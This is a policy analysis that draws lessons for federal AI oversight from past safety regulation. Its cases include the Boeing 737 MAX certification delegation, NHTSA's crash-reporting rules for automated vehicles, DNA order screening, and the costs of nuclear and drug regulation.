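An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, which is federal approval of a design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA lets a unit inside the company do much of the work behind these approvals. FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group that represents the agency, but Boeing pays the unit's members.

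Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. The delegated work included the plans covering MCAS, new flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' command. According to World of Aviation, the FAA office that supervised Boeing had just 47 employees.

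The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between its nose and the airflow, but the MCAS software acted on a reading from only one. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered the software more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people.

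The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed the crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the causes the report identified. Democratic staff wrote the report, but federal auditors also found serious weaknesses and concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

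Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The committee considered this clear evidence that the rules were flawed. An auditor who checked only whether Boeing had followed the process could therefore have passed the plane. The auditors under the White House accord could make the same mistake because, under its text, they assess only whether a developer's controls are operating as intended.

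Delegation does not always have such results. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, and the Senate Commerce Committee cites agency figures showing that the US death rate per passenger fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. Both MAX crashes happened abroad, however, so a domestic death rate would not include them. FAA engineers also never checked the 737 MAX by themselves, so nobody can say whether they would have caught the flaw. The investigators have stronger evidence that the checks failed because the people who could refuse approval didn't have the information they needed.

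Congress tried to fix this with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with their work. Before delegating a decision on a critical new design feature, the agency must review the manufacturer's assumptions, such as how quickly pilots will react. Two months later, Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that auditors believed "much work remains".

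In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not put back four bolts. This was a factory mistake, and the 2020 law was mainly about designs. In 2019 the FAA had taken back the delegated work of issuing airworthiness certificates for every 737 MAX, but that did not prevent the failure. An official inspecting a finished plane can't easily see bolts behind a wall panel.

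The FAA later compared the two arrangements directly. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes in alternate weeks. The FAA reports that findings on production quality were comparable over eight months, and it returned the whole task to Boeing on 20 July 2026. This is a better test than comparing different years, because the factory and workers were the same. But Boeing knew the FAA was watching and had a lot to gain, since it was increasing production at the time (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The test also concerned finished planes, not new designs like MCAS.

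H.R. 9925 avoids part of Boeing's problem because a verifier would send its findings to the developer and the government at the same time. But the verifier could still report only what it found. If Harbour's engineers made a new monitoring system sound routine, as Boeing did with MCAS, the verifier might not think to examine it.

### Crash reports from automated vehicles

In September 2017, NHTSA, which issued the automatic braking rule, invited companies developing self-driving cars to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. The guidance covered twelve subjects, including crash protection and cybersecurity, but companies did not have to publish anything, wait for approval or include crash figures. It also excluded driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which need an attentive driver. A company could describe its testing at length without mentioning any accidents, which made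 the assessments much like the AI safety frameworks that developers later published.

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, which had been voluntary. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them. By mid-May 2022, they had reported 392 crashes with driver assistance and 130 with automated driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, partly because its cars send crash data to the company automatically and those of many rivals don't. The reports gave outsiders their first list of individual crashes, but didn't include how far each company's cars had driven, so outsiders couldn't tell whose were safest.

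The order also made it riskier to withhold information about a crash. In October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had hit her. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later paid the agency $1.5 million and paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. A company that left the same fact out of a voluntary self-assessment would not have broken any reporting rule.

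NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now had five days to report serious crashes and no longer had to report some minor ones, including driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a car needed towing. If a company had 100 reportable crashes a year under the old rule and 30 were of that kind, it would now report 70 without becoming any safer. The change therefore weakened the record researchers would need to study its effect.

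Changes in enforcement can also distort reports. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear* studied French power stations between 2008 and 2015, using errors in local budget forecasts to identify changes in monitoring that were unrelated to safety. Where monitoring increased, plant managers more closely followed the rules for declaring incidents, but their care over safety did not increase significantly.

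Suppose a company has 20 reportable incidents a year and reports 10. If better-funded inspectors made it report 16, its record would look 60% worse, though the number of incidents hadn't changed. If officials then cut the inspectors' budget, the record would appear to improve. Anyone who compares AI incident reports before and after a change in federal policy will need some check on how many incidents companies leave out.

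### DNA orders without a settled standard

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, and many do so voluntarily. In April 2024, the Biden White House published a framework, required by the president's AI order, to make this screening more uniform. It applied to buyers, so from 26 April 2025 researchers spending federal money were to order only from suppliers that stated they followed its screening rules.

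Nine days after that date, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order called for screening that was more comprehensive and easier to verify, which suggested a stricter standard. But officials missed the 3 August 2025 deadline, leaving suppliers and their customers without a settled federal standard. A company planning to buy better screening software had a reason to wait for the new rules.

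In 2023, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Voluntary screening evidently had large gaps, though a supplier could reply that the fragments were legal to sell and individually harmless. Suppliers' screening has also improved without a federal requirement. After Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them, the software's makers wrote fixes. The researchers reported in October 2025 that the improved versions caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

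Neither result measures the effect of the May 2025 order. Researchers could learn much more by sending the same disguised purchase request to the same 38 suppliers again. If more of them refused it, the gap in federal rules would seem to matter less than the suppliers' own efforts or pressure from other governments.

### What strict rules can cost

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that rules made too expensive. American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, estimates that regulation costs each plant $60 million a year. For a plant with one large reactor, that would add somewhat less than $8 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. The estimate covers only costs, so it can't show whether the rules were worth having.

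Rules can also reduce safety directly. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, argue that each device added to a nuclear plant interacts with the rest of it and may create a new danger. They don't estimate the size of this effect, but MCAS, the software Boeing added to make the 737 MAX handle acceptably in certain situations, is a good example of it. In AI, a developer that keeps customers' conversations to look for misuse also creates a store of private data that someone could steal.

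Penalties may close firms instead of improving them. *Heterogeneous Enforcement* matched plants fined by federal workplace inspectors with similar unfined plants. Plants fined more than $100 per worker were 70% more likely to close. If 2% of such plants would have closed without a fine, 3.4% would close with one. Some of the fined plants may have neglected safety because they were already failing, as Hausman feared a nuclear owner might, and matching can't fully rule this out. The random inspections in California caused no detectable closures, which suggests that the size of the penalty matters more than the inspection itself.

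The fullest estimate of the harm from regulatory delay comes from medicines. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in exchange for deadlines on its decisions. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than 56,000 years, or 40% of their lowest estimate of the benefit.

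Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, however, reported in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The agency disputed their data. If the finding is correct, some reviewers hurried to finish on time, and an AI regulator with a 90-day limit might also rush its reviews.

Congress sped up drug reviews mostly by paying for more reviewers, and companies still had to show that their drugs were safe and effective. This suggests that an AI licensing law could avoid some delay without lowering its standard if developers' fees paid for enough testers. The comparison is weaker when it comes to limiting harm, because doctors can stop prescribing a harmful drug, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

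### How the cases match federal AI policy

The table sorts the main cases by what the government changed.

| Case | Type of change | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines after 1978 | Fewer market controls | Earlier trend | Accidents kept falling at about the same rate | Rose |
| Nuclear reactor sales | Fewer market controls | Reactors that utilities kept | Safety no worse, perhaps better | Hausman; Lei and Tsai |
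| 737 MAX design approval | Delegation | None | Officials missed a fatal flaw | House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |
| Boeing's airworthiness certificates, 2025–26 | Delegation | Alternate weeks under the FAA | Similar quality | FAA |
| French nuclear monitoring | Stronger enforcement | Changes in monitoring caused by budget errors | Better reporting, no clear gain in safety | *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear* |
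| Automated vehicle crash reports | Stricter disclosure rule in 2021, weaker in 2025 | None | More known about crashes, then less; effect on safety unknown | NHTSA |
| DNA screening | Safety rule suspended for revision | None | Unknown | White House |

When Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, he removed a reporting duty, so the closest match is NHTSA's loosening of its order on crash reports. The December 2025 order tried to remove state safety rules. The White House accord resembles the 2017 self-assessments but adds an auditor, and H.R. 9925 would combine a new rule with delegation to licensed outsiders. None of these is much like the airline case, where a safety regulator kept its full powers throughout.

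The studies with the best comparison groups examine kinds of change that have not happened in AI policy. Utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors and kept the rest, so researchers could compare the two groups. A government that weakens a safety rule usually does so for a whole industry on the same day, which leaves no such comparison, and it may also stop collecting the reports that would reveal the damage. Researchers therefore know more about what happens when a dangerous industry faces competition under a strong safety regulator than about what happens when the regulator requires less.
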